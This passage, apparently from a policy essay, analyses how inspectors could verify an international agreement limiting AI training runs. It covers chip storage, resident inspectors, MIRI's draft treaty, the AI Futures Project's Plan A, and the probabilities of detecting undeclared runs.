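The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains rules that would help with storage, although it does not propose storage itself. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had supervised their destruction, so an operator could not explain a gap in the count by claiming to have thrown the missing chips away.

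### From visits to permanent presence

The United States kept inspectors at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made missiles that the treaty banned, and it went on making a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans could not enter the factory, but they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases x-ray it. *If you can't trust then verify* puts the watch at two decades, which fits if it includes the years the Americans stayed under a later treaty, until 2009.

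Gate control worked for missiles because they are too big to hide. It would work fairly well for chips too. A full rack weighs more than a tonne. One person could smuggle out a single chip in a bag, but removing 4,000 chips at one a day would take eleven years. Inspectors at the gate could also look for new chips, cables and transmitters coming in.

Data is much harder to control, because the guards would have to search every employee every day for a drive that might hold a model. A slow external cable only slows transfers over the network. Even if someone compressed a trillion-parameter model to one bit per parameter, sending it over a one-megabit-per-second link would take about 12 days. But the operator might not need to move the model, because it could run the model on the same site.

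Inspectors at an AI site would therefore have to work inside as well as at the gate, as some domestic inspectors already do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. These inspectors work for the host government, which has much less reason to fear them than it would foreign inspectors.

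During a surge, the parties could gradually move from visits to permanent presence. A full team would count the chips, trace the cables and install seals and cameras, then leave two people behind and go on to the next site. These residents could inspect without giving notice, which solves most of the timing problem. The missile treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at each factory, but the same number at each of 200 data centres would require 6,000 people, so small resident teams are the only realistic option. Their job would be easiest at sites that were off or had restricted connections, where a person with modest training can check most of what matters.

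### Two proposals for an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published the draft treaty mentioned above in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors would have continuing access. One possible rule suggested in the draft is that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport.

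The draft's remedy for inadequate monitoring is shutdown. Its researchers expect secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they think the parties will probably need either constant on-site monitoring or chips that are switched off. They would let the technical body choose the methods for each site, including limits on connections, chip speed and the number formats the chips can use.

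The technical body decides when monitoring has become inadequate, but the United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. On a plain reading, either could therefore block a finding that would require it to switch off its own machines. An agreement that relied on shutdown after a failed check would need to exempt that finding from the veto or make the shutdown automatic.

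Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026, is less restrictive. The group, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but keep most data centres running as monitored "white sites". According to *Introducing Plan A*, auditors would make sure the monitoring technology was in place and nobody had tampered with it, while others in the chip factories would check that new chips went to white sites. Each side could then be confident that it could audit at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

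The remaining 1.5% could still be significant. In a country with chips equal to two million H100s, that share would equal 30,000 H100s, enough to finish Shavit's run in about seven weeks at full speed. Adding inspectors at the white sites would not help with those chips.

Critics of Plan A doubt that the two governments could keep such an arrangement going. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. It argues that monitoring may show whether a state has broken a rule, but gives the state no reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. It also notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet.

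*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more specific problem. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's computing power by sacrificing its own, but the plan has no procedure for settling lesser disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a dispute about a new training method ends with the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other by telephone. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited better designs. That may be true in general, but such bargaining is a poor basis for a surge. A broken check is ambiguous, so the two sides would interpret it differently and have only weeks to agree.

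The essay also objects to the surveillance that Plan A makes possible. The plan's taps would give governments access to readable text from most AI use, at a time when people may be using AI for almost everything. Restricted or sealed sites protect users' secrets but provide less of the service users want.

### A test for when inspection is enough

Daley asks how large an undeclared training run an agreement must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. A test of whether inspection is enough should also account for the host's secrets, so the parties need to agree on those three thresholds and on the most that inspectors may learn.

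Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting Shavit's training run at the example site without seeing any code or user data. The operator could use all 100,000 chips for 15 days or hide the run on 4,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would have a week to detect the faster run. Daley argues that under an agreement, detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

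**Running normally.** If inspectors visit weekly and have a 30% chance of recognising a forbidden workload on each visit, they have a 30% chance of catching the fast run within a week and a 51% chance by the time it ends. Their chance of catching the slow run would reach 90% after seven visits, but only if the operator could not fool them in the same way each time. To do better than 30% per visit, they would probably have to read code. The site fails the test unless it has trustworthy taps.

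**Restricted connections.** The site has about 780 pods. An operator would have to rewire nearly all of them for the fast run, so checking a handful would reveal the rewiring. The slow run needs 32 pods, and inspectors who check 55 have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those under the sampling rule. They learn how the pods are connected but nothing about the code. The site passes as long as there are no hidden transmitters and training still needs much more traffic than serving users.

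At a site that is switched off and sealed, even the slow run would need 5.6 megawatts, which working meters would show within minutes. If the meters might be faulty, inspectors could check the seals on 56 of the 1,400 racks. If the operator had switched on 56 racks, this check would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would learn almost nothing else about the site, and it passes easily.

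**Guarded storage.** Guards would see racks leaving. If they missed the removal, a recount of 56 racks would give the same 90% chance of detecting it. This is the only state in which the alarm would come before the chips had done any forbidden work. Inspectors learn the number and type of chips the operator owns.

The percentages depend on assumptions that the parties could test in advance. Daley recommends exercises with agreed threats, independent repetition and published ranges of uncertainty. But whether 90% is high enough is a political judgement, like the quotas in the test-ban talks. Technical evidence can only narrow the range, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and present it as proof that verification is impossible. This would be harder to do during a surge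 if the governments had already agreed on the numbers.

### Whether one missed run would be too many

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against worst-case thinking in verification. Both come from nuclear policy, and they observe that the greater a technology's possible consequences, the harder governments there find it to dismiss worst-case scenarios. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. A government that thought this way during a surge could reject any result short of certainty, and would then have to switch everything off or leave the agreement.

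Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold nearly the opposite view, writing that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though several more states acquired nuclear weapons, but the researchers think a single superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A 10% chance of missing a decisive run would therefore be too high for them.

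Much of the disagreement is about what a state would gain by cheating successfully. With a 90% chance of detection, a state that cheats loses on average unless the prize is worth more than nine times the penalty. That chance would probably deter a state that hopes for a lead of a few months, but it would not deter one that expects permanent dominance, since no realistic penalty is a ninth as large as that prize. Daley adds that a state expecting a lasting monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring. The institute's researchers would answer that the prize does not exist because superintelligence would destroy the winner too, but a government tempted to cheat may not believe them.

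The governments could accept different levels of risk at different sites. A data centre with 4,000 H100s needs a year to complete Shavit's run, so inspectors could let it operate normally and still have months to find a violation. Colossus 2, with the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s, could finish the same run in about a day. No schedule of visits could give warning in that time, so if attestation failed, a site of that size would need trustworthy taps already in place, restricted connections or a shutdown.
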